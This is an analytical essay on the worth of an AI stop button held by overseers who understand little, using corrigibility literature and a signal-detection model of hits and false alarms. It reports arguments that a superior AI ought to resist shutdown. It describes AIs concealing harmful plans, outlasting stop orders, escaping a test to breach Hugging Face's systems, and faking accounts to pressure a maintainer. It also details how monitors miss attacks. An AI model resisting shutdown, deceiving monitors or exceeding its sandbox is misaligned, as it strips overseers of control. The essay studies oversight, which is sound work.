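# What a stop button is worth when the people holding it understand little

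## Why a stop button might be worthless, and the case that it is not

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. The overseers are whoever has the right to stop the system, which in practice means a developer's staff and perhaps one day a public authority. AI safety researchers treat corrigibility as a problem because they expect capable systems to lack it by default. A system that stays switched on and keeps its present goal will usually achieve more of that goal, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and retraining. This holds even if the programmers made a mistake in the goal and the system knows it.

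*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition of a corrigible AI, which has at least four conditions. The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers. And it preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

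Most of the paper concerns a toy case, an agent with a shutdown button. The paper looks for a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) under which the agent would shut down when someone pressed the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise do its work. None of the proposals it examines meets all five requirements.

If engineers built an AI that met every condition, its overseers could correct it whenever they liked, but they might not do so at the right moments. Some critics of corrigibility think that overseers should not even try to correct an AI much cleverer than themselves.

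### A crude stop and richer powers

Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word in the broadest sense, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep effective control of resources. The LessWrong wiki's entry on corrigibility separates an AI that merely does not interfere with correction from one that actively helps, for instance by rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction". A crude stop gives overseers far less power than Christiano has in mind, because they can halt the AI or let it run but cannot redirect or repair it.

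Overseers need to know very different things to use each of these powers. To redirect an AI, they have to say what it should do instead. To retrain it, they have to know roughly what is wrong with its goals or beliefs and what would be better. To stop it, they only have to judge whether halting now is better than carrying on. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the shutdown problem similarly, as getting an AI to take one more yes-or-no answer from humans into its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares half regret the name, because they were mainly interested in letting people change an AI's goals. But the narrow case is the right place to start when asking what ignorant overseers can do. If they can benefit from giving one yes-or-no answer, any broader power that includes a stop is worth at least as much to them, provided they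 use only the stop.

### The objection

The argument that the right to correct a superhuman AI is worthless has four steps.

1. A right to correct an AI is worth something only if using it makes things go better than they would have gone otherwise.
2. A correction makes things go better only if the corrector knows better than the AI what ought to happen.
3. The overseers of a superhuman AI will not know better.
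4. So the right to correct it adds nothing.

The third step has the most published support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, probably states it most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. He writes that human beings "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". The AI searches through options that people never consider. Its outputs take effect through the whole of the real world, which nobody knows completely. And a plan that achieves something people could not achieve by themselves must rest on some fact they lacked, so they cannot trace where it leads using only what they already know. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could look at the whole design and still not see why the air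 comes out cold. He adds that an AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, and that human operators make systematic, predictable errors.

Yudkowsky supplies the third step of this argument but not the fourth, and he does not conclude that a stop is useless. He was arguing against plans in which people vet an AI's scheme before anyone carries it out. In the same essay, he treats corrigible AI as one of two basic approaches to the problem, though he thinks neither is workable.

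The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar view from unpredictability. He argues that nobody can accurately monitor AI systems for safety, because new behaviours emerge as the systems grow and their parts interact. He cites van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who proved that no observer can always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules. But an inspector who can't catch every violation might still catch most of them, so the proof rules out certainty without showing that overseers do no better than chance.

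Political theory offers a broader version of the argument that a stop button might be worthless. Legislatures already hand power to bodies that know more than they do, such as central banks, and this works because the legislature can watch how the body performs and take the power back. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that such arrangements depend on a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. A superintelligent agent could understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Adding more checks might not help much, because they all rely on the same capacity for oversight and would weaken together. However, Rost also says that using an override should not require abilities that the body holding it lacks. A crude stop button is more likely to meet that requirement than a power to redirect the agent, though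 how likely depends on what the overseer has to notice before pressing it.

*Against corrigibility* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of the argument about values. It grants for the sake of argument that developers could make an AI corrigible, but denies that they should. It sees no strong reason to expect humans to be better than machines at working out what is good, and likens a superintelligence under human authority to an adult in a world full of children. One commenter goes further, arguing that an AI that foresees the side effects of its own shutdown better than people do ought to avoid being shut down, much as a self-driving car should not let a toddler press its stop button. But the post accepts that some deference makes sense for present systems, which it compares to "super-genius children", brilliant in some ways but not yet fit to decide how developers should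 train them. This exception matters because nobody knows in advance when, or at what level of ability, an AI's judgement about itself becomes trustworthy.

### The reply

The weak point of the argument is its second step, which treats the overseer and the AI as two advisers to the same client, so that the better-informed one should be followed. An AI's knowledge helps its overseers only as far as the AI is aiming at what they want. People want a stop button mainly for cases when the AI is aiming at something else or part of its reasoning has gone wrong. Another commenter on *Against corrigibility* imagines a prototype whose faulty forecasting leads it to believe that its own shutdown will cause a plague of giant moon frogs. Its engineers should still turn it off and look for the bug, even though it might be better than they are at nearly everything else.

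The useful comparison is between a world in which the overseers can stop the AI and the same world in which they cannot. Railways put an emergency brake where passengers can reach it, although passengers know much less than the driver about running a train. A passenger may see a coat caught in a door. The passenger needs discernment, meaning that the decision to pull the brake has to track, at least loosely, whether the train is doing harm. Someone who pulled it at random would have no discernment, but a passenger can have some without being able to drive the train as well as the driver. It is harder to say how much is enough, because false alarms interrupt journeys needlessly. The answer depends on how bad the harms are and how valuable the uninterrupted journeys are.

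Defenders of even a crude stop can make three separate claims for it.

The first claim is that people can act on flagrant warning signs, meaning events they can recognise as alarming without understanding the AI's plans. For example, someone in the thirteenth century could have noticed that an air conditioner was on fire without knowing how it worked. The claim fails if harm comes without signs, if the AI hides them, or if the first sign is the disaster itself. Holtman (2019) makes this last point about loopholes in an AI's goals. A corrigible agent will not resist when people fix a loophole they have discovered, but discovering one "might not always be a survivable event". Holtman concludes that developers should make the AI's original goals as safe as they can and treat corrigibility as one layer of protection among several.

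The second claim is that a stop gains time. During a pause, which is a stop that overseers can lift after investigating, they can read the logs, run tests and bring in people who know more. This bears directly on the third step of the objection, because it means that the overseers' ignorance is not fixed. Overseers who cannot tell on Monday whether a project is dangerous may be able to tell by Friday. They don't even need to judge when to stop, since a pause at a date set in advance would also give them time. But the investigation has to teach them something, and the situation outside the project must not change too much in the meantime. *AGI Ruin* is pessimistic about both conditions. It argues that learning that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not teach anyone how to build a stronger one that has no such plan, and that if one company refuses to run its system, another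 may destroy the world two years later.

Another argument for the button is that stopping keeps options open. Overseers can usually restart a harmless project they halted, but they can't undo the damage from a lethal one they let finish. The extra value of a choice that lets people decide later, when they know more, is called option value. It can make stopping sensible even when the overseers think the AI is more likely than not to be harmless. But the argument requires the stop to be easy to reverse and the harm to be hard to reverse. Neither is guaranteed, since a halted project may miss its opportunity and some of the harm an AI does will be reparable. Keeping options open is also of little use if the overseers learn nothing in the meantime.

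### Three conditions that make a stop sufficient

These claims show how a stop button might have some value. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) looked for conditions under which an AI with an off switch is sure to be worth having on average. In their model, the AI acts, the overseer sees something and gives an instruction H, and the AI acts again. H = 0 means "stop". S represents what happens next, and S = 0 means that the AI and any helpers it created have shut down. U is the benefit to the overseer, with zero as neutral. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The bot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to leave, or might respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window.

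*Obedience* means that the AI stops when told:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

In words, if the instruction is "stop", the AI shuts down with probability one. The "do" means that someone sets the instruction from outside, whatever the overseer would otherwise have said, so the condition covers even orders the overseer was never going to give. The chatbot with the new window does not meet this condition.

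*Vigilance* means that the human says stop whenever it is needed. Write I for the information the overseer has at the time, and U₀ for the benefit if the AI shuts down:

if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. So the overseer must say "stop" whenever carrying on has a lower expected benefit than stopping, given that information. Carey and Everitt require this to hold with probability one.

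*Caution* means that stopping does no net harm:

E[U₀] ≥ 0

They added this condition to close a loophole. An AI could obey every order and still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant overseer has no reason to press the button if pressing it would cause a disaster.

An AI that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected benefit, and the proof is short. Divide the situations that the overseer might face into those where stopping has the higher expected benefit and all the rest. Where stopping is better, a vigilant overseer says "stop" and an obedient AI stops, so the overseer gets the benefit of stopping. In all the other situations carrying on is at least as good as stopping, because that is how the division was made. The result is therefore never worse in expectation than stopping would have been, whatever the situation. Averaging over all of them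 gives

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

where the first inequality comes from obedience and vigilance, and the second from caution.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that the guarantee fails without a vigilant overseer. In its example, an AI tells its overseer the truth and acts only after hearing "on", but the overseer says "on" every time. If the action is worth −2 and being off is worth −1, the expected result is −2, even though the AI is fully corrigible. The proof also includes the opposite case, an AI that disables its switch at once, never consults anybody, and happens to do a little good. This is about as close as the literature comes to a theorem that corrigibility can be worthless. But the proof assumes an overseer who responds to nothing, so it shows only that a button does no good if nobody presses it.

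### Paying for ignorance with lost benefits

Vigilance is defined relative to the overseer's information, so someone who sees very little can still be vigilant if they draw the right conclusion from what they see. If the definition required deep understanding, that would concede the argument to the objector. The condition rules out misplaced trust, as when an overseer lets an AI run because of a reassuring report, even though AIs of that kind write reassuring reports whatever they are doing.

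An overseer who understands nothing can still be vigilant by pressing the button every time, because Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance allows more stops than necessary. If the AI is also obedient and cautious, the guarantee holds. But stopping the AI every time also prevents all the good it would have done. An overseer who knows more about what the AI is going to do can press less often and still be vigilant.

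Suppose an AI proposes 100 projects, of which 90 would each do 2 units of good and 10 would each do 50 units of harm, and that stopping a project costs nothing. An overseer who lets everything through loses 320 units, a perfect judge gains 180, and an overseer who stops everything gets zero. Now suppose an overseer can recognise only a broad class of alarming projects, which contains all 10 harmful projects and 30 beneficial ones. If she stops the whole class, the remaining 60 projects bring in 120, two thirds of what the perfect judge gets, even though she can't tell which of the 40 stopped projects were harmful. But if three harmful projects fall outside that class, the gain of 120 becomes a loss of 30. A vigilant overseer who knew this would have to stop the unalarming projects too, and would be back at zero.

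A real procedure already works partly on this principle. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. They do not have to establish that the agent is doing harm, or even understand what it is doing, and the company accepts some needless pauses as a result. The rule applies only after an alert, so it does not address dangers that the monitor misses.

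### What has to be checked

Carey and Everitt's conditions turn a general dispute about whether humans are clever enough into questions about a particular AI and the people in charge of it. Carey and Everitt stress that their combined property describes the AI and its overseer together, so an AI that is safe with one overseer may not be safe with a more trusting one.

Obedience depends on whether the order to stop reaches everything that needs to stop. Unlike a simple machine, a powerful AI system has no single plug to pull, because it runs across many computers, as Axios points out. An AI may also have passed its work on to other agents by the time the order comes. Until then, it has to leave the stop mechanism alone, even when it has good reason to think the person at the button is a poor judge.

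Vigilance is the condition that ignorance undermines, and no real overseer meets it as written. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that probability one is a strict requirement and expect existing methods to fall short of it in some cases. Anthropic figures reported by Axios suggest how large the shortfall can be. In ten trials of the company's automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks were never caught and only 8 were caught every time. The definition also poses a difficulty in principle, because it refers to what is truly good for the overseer. Anyone who could write that down in full could have given it to the AI as its goal and would hardly need the button. To work out what a button is worth with real overseers, one therefore has to estimate how often they stop harmful courses of action and how often they stop harmless ones.

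Caution concerns the harm that stopping can itself cause. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system running an electricity network, where switching off abruptly may be dangerous. But U₀ also includes everything the AI did before the order arrived. An AI that causes a disaster before anyone presses the button fails the condition, however promptly it then shuts down. Even an overseer who presses the button every time has no guarantee against such a disaster.

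## Calculating the value of a stop button held by a poor judge

The value of a stop button to real overseers depends on how often they miss harmful courses of action, how often they stop harmless ones, and how bad each kind of mistake is. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, describes such errors for any yes-or-no decision based on unreliable evidence.

### Hits and false alarms

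*Signal Detection Theory*, Landy's chapter for a handbook of research methods, starts with someone on a foggy street who thinks a person may be walking towards them. Their evidence is faint sounds and outlines. It tends to be stronger when a person is there, but its strength varies from one occasion to the next, so the observer needs a threshold, or criterion, above which to say "yes". Saying "yes" is a hit if someone is there and a false alarm if not. Saying "no" is a miss if someone is there and a correct rejection if not.

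With a stop button, the overseer looks for a harmful course of action instead of a person in the fog, and she answers "yes" by pressing the button. The hit rate, h, is the probability that she stops a harmful course, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that she stops a harmless one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people search for cues that something is going wrong.

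Someone can have a high hit rate and still be a poor judge. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. According to the simplest version of the theory, their memories are equally good, and the second person just says "yes" more readily. Similarly, an overseer who presses the stop button every time has a hit rate of 100% without distinguishing between cases at all.

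### The formula

Suppose an AI is about to take a course of action. Let p be the probability that the course is harmful, S the harm that can still be avoided when the overseer presses the button, and C the benefit lost by stopping a harmless course. The baseline is the same situation with nobody ever pressing the button.

- If the course is harmful and the overseer stops it, which has probability p × h, the button saves S.
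- If the course is harmful and she lets it run, the harm happens just as it would have without the button, so the difference is zero.
- If the course is harmless and she stops it, which has probability (1 − p) × f, the button costs C.
- If the course is harmless and she lets it run, there is again no difference.

Adding these up gives the value of the button:

V = p h S − (1 − p) f C

This application to a stop button is an illustration, not an established model of AI oversight, but the arithmetic is old. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a measure of the same form in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (*Science*, 1884). Medical statisticians still use it to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth having. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) defines it as the share of patients rightly treated times the benefit of treating them,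 minus the share wrongly treated times the loss.

The formula treats every course of action as either harmful or harmless. It also assumes that the overseer is as likely to catch large harms as small ones. If an AI hides its most damaging plans most carefully, she will avert less harm than the average suggests. However, C is lower if she can lift the stop later.

### Four overseers

The numbers in this example are invented. A course of action has a 2% chance of being harmful, so p = 0.02. If harmful, it does 1,000 units of harm in total, but half of that happens before anyone could react, so S = 500. Stopping a harmless course loses 30 units.

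| Overseer | h | f | V | Share of the perfect judge's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Weak judge | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 15% |
| Acts only on flagrant warning signs | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 10% |
| Presses at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.97 | Below zero |

For the weak judge, the button is worth 1.53, which is 0.02 × 0.3 × 500 = 3 for the hits minus 0.98 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.47 for the false alarms. The last column shows the button's residual value, which is its value to a poor judge as a share of its value to someone who makes no mistakes.

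The button has a residual value of 15% even though the judge is weak. She misses seven out of ten harmful courses, and only about one in nine of her stops prevents any harm. She is right about 94% of the time, while someone who never presses the button is right 98% of the time, because 98% of courses are harmless.

Accuracy is a bad guide here because it counts every error as equally serious. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) shows this with simulated decisions. In one setting, a false alarm was penalized 15 points and a miss 1 point. The criterion with the most correct answers earned 7.1 points, while a less accurate criterion that said "yes" less often earned 7.5. With a stop button the imbalance is reversed, because a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, so the overseer should accept some extra errors to catch more of the harm.

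A stop button can be worth having even if the overseer catches few harmful courses, because a disaster she misses is no worse than it would have been without the button. An overseer who catches one harmful course in ten gets a tenth of the possible benefit. Her only losses come from false alarms, so if those are rare enough, the button does more good than harm. This is why the person who acts only on flagrant signs does almost as well as the weak judge while catching a third as many harmful courses.

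### The break-even condition

The button is worth having when p h S is greater than (1 − p) f C. Rearranging gives

h / f > (1 − p) C / (p S)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 29.4 / 10 = 2.94, so the overseer has to be about three times as likely to stop a harmful course as a harmless one. The weak judge's ratio is 6, and the ratio for flagrant signs is 100. Someone who presses at random has a ratio of 1, however often they press.

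An overseer can also use the same figure to decide when to press. Landy works out the best criterion for an observer who knows the odds and the payoffs. In this example, the observer should say "yes" when the evidence is at least 2.94 times as likely if the signal is present as if it is absent. In Rousson and Zumbrunn's version of the rule, the overseer should press whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above C / (S + C), which here is 30 / 530, or 5.7% (about one in eighteen).

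To apply either rule, she needs only the ratio of C to S, not their sizes. This helps because nobody can put a reliable figure on a catastrophe. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019) describe a similar difficulty in medicine in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*. Doctors usually cannot measure the profit from a correct treatment or the loss from a needless one, but they can make an acceptable assumption about the ratio. An overseer might likewise be able to say that averting a disaster is worth accepting at least ten needless stops, even if she can't put a money value on either.

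The ratio h/f determines whether the button is worth having, but not how much it is worth. The overseer who waits for flagrant signs has a far better ratio than the weak judge, yet her button is worth less because she lets so much harm through. Wixted warns against treating this ratio as a theory-free measure of ability. On the theory's measure, the distance between the two kinds of evidence in standard deviations, the overseer who waits is the better judge, at about 1.8 against 1.1. If the evidence came in smooth gradations, as the theory assumes, she could raise her button's value from 0.97 to about 4.2 by also acting on weaker signs. But an overseer who understands little may not see any weaker signs. If she can recognize a fire but can't tell anything else from a normal day, a lower threshold would only bring more false alarms.

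### Not running the AI at all

V compares having the button with never pressing it, but overseers could also press it every time or leave the AI switched off from the start. Other fields routinely make comparisons with fixed policies like these. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a medical classifier as useful only if it does better than both treating everybody and treating nobody. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasts, scores a forecast by how much expense it saves over the best fixed policy, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) does the same for road crews, who could always take protective action or never take it.

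Now suppose a harmless course is worth 30 units in total and stopping it loses all of them. The expected results are then as follows.

| Policy | p = 2% | p = 4% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not run the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run it and never press | 9.4 | −11.2 | −73 |
| Run it with the weak judge | 10.93 | −6.64 | −59.35 |
| Run it and press every time | −10 | −20 | −50 |
| Run it with a perfect judge | 19.4 | 8.8 | −23 |

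At a 2% risk of harm, the AI is worth running even without a stop button, and the weak judge's button adds slightly to its value. At 4%, her button is worth 4.56, three times its value at 2%, but only because running the AI has become a bad idea. She reduces the loss, but the developer could avoid it entirely by not running the AI. At 10%, she would do better to press the button every time than to use her judgement. Even a perfect judge can't make the AI worth running at that level of risk, because half of the harm happens before she can act.

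At 10% a random presser's button also has a positive value. Blind pressing pays whenever p S is greater than (1 − p) C, which in this example means whenever p is above 5.7%. To separate this effect from good judgement, one can split the formula into two parts:

V = (h − f) p S + f [p S − (1 − p) C]

The first part is the value of discernment, which is zero for anyone who stops harmful and harmless courses equally often. The second part is the value of pressing blindly at the rate f. At p = 2%, the weak judge's discernment is worth 2.5 and her blind pressing loses 0.97. At p = 10%, her discernment is worth 12.5 and her blind pressing adds 1.15. The random presser, who has no discernment, also gains 1.15. That gain comes entirely from distrust of the AI, and people who distrust it that much would do better to leave it off than to switch it on and press at random. If a stop loses all the benefits,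 switching the AI on and stopping it every time can never beat leaving it off. The exception is an AI that does much of its good before the stop, because C is then small and even an AI worth running may be worth stopping blindly later.

A stop button held by a poor judge justifies running only slightly more dangerous systems. Without a button, the AI in this example is worth running if the chance of harm is below about 2.9%. The weak judge raises that limit to about 3.2%. The benefit is also easy to lose if the button makes people less careful. If having it led the developer to accept a 2.2% chance of harm instead of 2%, the extra risk would cancel the benefit.

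### Testing the pessimistic cases

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps p = 2% and C = 30.

| Assumption | Weak judge | Flagrant signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| Half as much harm left to avoid (S = 250) | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A fifth as much harm left to avoid (S = 100) | −0.87 | 0.17 |
| Hit rate falls to the false-alarm rate | −0.97 | −0.02 |
| The AI hides every harmful course (h = 0) | −1.47 | −0.03 |

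**The hit rate falls.** Ordinary people can spot unwanted behaviour quite well when someone describes it clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task needed. That makes h about 0.60 and f about 0.06, so the button in the worked example would be worth 4.2, or 42% of its value with a perfect judge.

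The overseers of a superhuman system would probably not match these rates. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, and nobody was trying to fool them. Their hit rate also depended on the procedure. Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, mostly telling the assistant to ask first, and then approved more of the overreach when it asked. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who decided on each action one by one.

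Harmful actions were also common in that experiment, at seven out of 18, and people miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on searches such as baggage screening, in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% just because the targets became rarer. The searchers became more reluctant to say "yes", so their false alarms usually fell as well, but they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. This is less damaging for a stop button than it sounds, because an overseer whose h and f fall together is getting closer to acting only on flagrant signs.

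The button is worth much less if harmful courses start to look like harmless ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. The participants easily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, and some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. If most harm from a superhuman AI resembles a silent defect, the judge's hit rate will fall while her false alarms continue. The weak judge's button becomes worthless once her hit rate drops from 30% to 14.7%, even though she is still nearly three times as likely to stop a harmful course as a harmless one.

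**The alarm comes late.** The formula multiplies the hit rate, h, by the harm left to avoid, S, so halving either one lowers the button's value by the same amount. The weak judge breaks even when S falls to 245. The overseer who waits for flagrant signs breaks even at about 15, because she raises so few false alarms. This comparison probably overstates her advantage, since it gives both overseers the same S. Signs that anyone can recognise are likely to appear later than subtle ones, when more of the harm has already happened.

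A supervisor may also notice trouble and fail to avert it. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), five AI models supervised other AI agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund, the supervisor could replace the agent's action, but only once per run. Each supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and on between one and eight of the 25 that were heading for success. Yet they raised the success rate on the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 but achieved the smallest gain. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. These supervisors had to find a correction, whereas someone with a crude stop only has to halt the agent in time. But even a near-perfect hit rate would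 not guarantee that halting the agent prevents most of the harm.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure in people's interactions with AI agents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible, but nobody had a real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 42 cases, someone tried to stop the agent or hand control to a person, but this did not restore human control. In the formula, S is zero for the action in each of the first group's cases. The second group's cases should count as misses, even though the overseer noticed the problem, because h has to measure stops that succeed.

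**The AI misleads the overseer.** An AI that wants to avoid being stopped has reason to make its harmful plans look safe, but no similar reason to do so for its harmless ones. The overseer may then be more likely to stop a harmless course than a harmful one, which puts h below f. For example, if the weak judge keeps her 5% false-alarm rate but catches only 1% of harmful courses, her button is worth −1.37. The blind part of the formula is already negative at p = 2%, and her judgement now lowers the button's value further.

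Of the three cases, concealment destroys the button's value fastest. Late alarms usually take away only part of the benefit, because some harmful courses will still be slow enough to stop. A single reliable method of concealment could reduce the hit rate to zero for all harmful courses at once, and the overseer would see no change in her own work. She would still stop harmless projects at the usual rate and might take those stops as evidence that she was vigilant.

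Still, concealment alone can't make the button's net loss larger than the loss from her false alarms, (1 − p) f C. That is 1.47 for the weak judge, slightly less than the button was worth to her before, and 0.03 for the overseer who acts only on flagrant signs. The more cautious overseer has less to gain from the button, but she risks very little by having it even if the AI deceives her completely. This limit depends on her false alarms staying rare. An AI that could provoke needless stops, perhaps to make her lose confidence in the button, would raise f, and each extra percentage point of false alarms cancels the gain from 2.94 percentage points of hits. The button becomes worthless when the false-alarm rate reaches 10.2% for the weak judge or 3.4% for the other overseer.

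### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a superhuman system. The experiments measured hit and false-alarm rates for current agents, mostly on office tasks and programming, and those rates may not apply to a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. People disagree widely about p, and the AI may have its own estimate. S depends on how quickly the harm would unfold, and this kind of harm has never happened.

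The overseers' hit rate is also harder to measure than their false-alarm rate. They could learn the false-alarm rate fairly quickly, because harmless courses are common and they can investigate each one they stop. To learn the hit rate, they need harmful courses, which are only one in fifty at p = 2%, and they would have to find out about the ones they let through. They can run drills with simulated attacks instead, but the results apply to a real attack only if it would be no better hidden than the simulated ones.

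## Warning signs that an overseer with little understanding can act on

Obvious warning signs help an overseer only if harmful courses of action usually produce them, harmless ones usually don't, and she notices them while much of the harm is still to come.

The table sorts five candidate signs by what the overseer needs to recognise them, starting with the least demanding. Nobody has measured how often any of them accompanies harm from AI, so the entries are rough judgements.

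| Sign | What the overseer needs | Does harm produce it? | Does it mislead? | Does it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible injury or damage | Eyes | Usually, if the harm is physical | Seldom, except about the cause | Only if more harm is still to come |
| Complaints from outsiders | A way for outsiders to reach her | Often, if victims notice the harm | Often | Seldom before the first harm |
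| Outages and unusual resource use | A record of what is normal | Sometimes | Very often | Sometimes |
| Breach of a fixed rule | The rule and a way to detect breaches | Often, if the rule covers the AI's route to harm | Sometimes | Usually |
| Refusal to account for an action | A question and a way to check the answer | Seldom, if the AI can invent an answer | Often, if its true reasons are hard to explain | Yes, if she asks before the action |

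### Damage and complaints

An overseer needs no training to recognise a fire or an emptied bank account. Such damage is good evidence that something is wrong, though the AI may not have caused it. By the time she sees it, some of the harm has already happened, so the value of stopping the AI depends on how the harm is spread over time. Suppose an AI is going to poison 1,000 people. An overseer who stops it after the first day saves 990 of them if it poisons ten a day, but nobody if it poisons everyone at once.

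Alex Zhu discussed this problem on LessWrong in 2018 with Ryan Carey, who later wrote *Human Control* with Tom Everitt. Zhu had written an essay comparing a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah. The messiah's followers would think of him as corrigible because he listens to criticism, is open about his intentions and sincerely tries to help them. But he might also decide that they should all drink cyanide together, and they might happily do it. Carey replied that corrigibility should help even when an AI's intentions are somewhat wrong. A corrigible messiah might poison a few followers, but he would stop once the others found out and told him to, whereas an incorrigible one might carry on.

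In the same comment, Carey conceded that a corrigible messiah could secretly poison everyone at once, so that an order to stop would come too late. But Carey saw no reason why he would, since a messiah who believes he is doing his followers good has nothing to hide, and they should be able to see what he is doing. Carey made an exception for an AI so much more intelligent than people that it acted too fast and too strangely for them to follow. Zhu agreed with almost all of this and revised the essay to say that a corrigible superintelligence would probably avoid killing everyone. Zhu still feared that it would lead people, without anyone objecting, into a future that wasted most of what they could have achieved.

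Visible damage is most useful as a warning sign when harm happens a little at a time and the AI does not hide it. In the forum discussion *Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all*, one commenter points out that when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began promoting Nazism in July 2025, its developers corrected it within a week. Anyone could read the posts and see what was wrong. Another commenter answers that Grok allowed the correction only because it was not superintelligent. This objection is about whether an AI would obey, and leaves open whether people would notice the problem.

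Outsiders may notice harm that the overseer's tools miss, because the harm happens to them. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led OpenAI to the agents.

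Most complaints are less informative. A system with millions of users will get complaints every day, many of them from people who dislike a result. An overseer who stopped the AI after each one would never let it run. She could choose to act only on complaints she can check, such as a report of an unexplained login, but she would then miss victims who can't say what happened to them.

An AI may also interfere with the outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models it was testing in July 2026 had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. But an AI that can create fake supporters could also file fake complaints, and overseers who had dealt with enough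 of these might ignore a real one.

### Outages, broken rules and missing explanations

An overseer can notice an outage or a jump in computer use without knowing its cause, as long as she knows what is normal. Most outages have ordinary causes, so stopping the AI after every one would produce many false alarms. She could instead investigate the outage, as OpenAI's staff did in July when a server failed and they found that test agents had taken control of it.

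Long effort on one task may be a better sign. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that agents became more likely to probe the limits of their test environment the longer they could work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to help each other. With only a clock and a list of unsolved tasks, an overseer could notice an agent that had been stuck for an unusually long time. But developers want agents to be persistent, since hard problems take a long time to solve, and a strict time limit would also stop an agent that was about to succeed honestly.

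Breaches of fixed rules are more promising warning signs because they can come before any damage. If an AI connects to the internet without permission, the overseer can stop it without knowing why it connected. OpenAI is also adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research systems. Such a tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If an AI tries to use the password, the overseer can tell that it has been looking where it shouldn't, whatever its reason.

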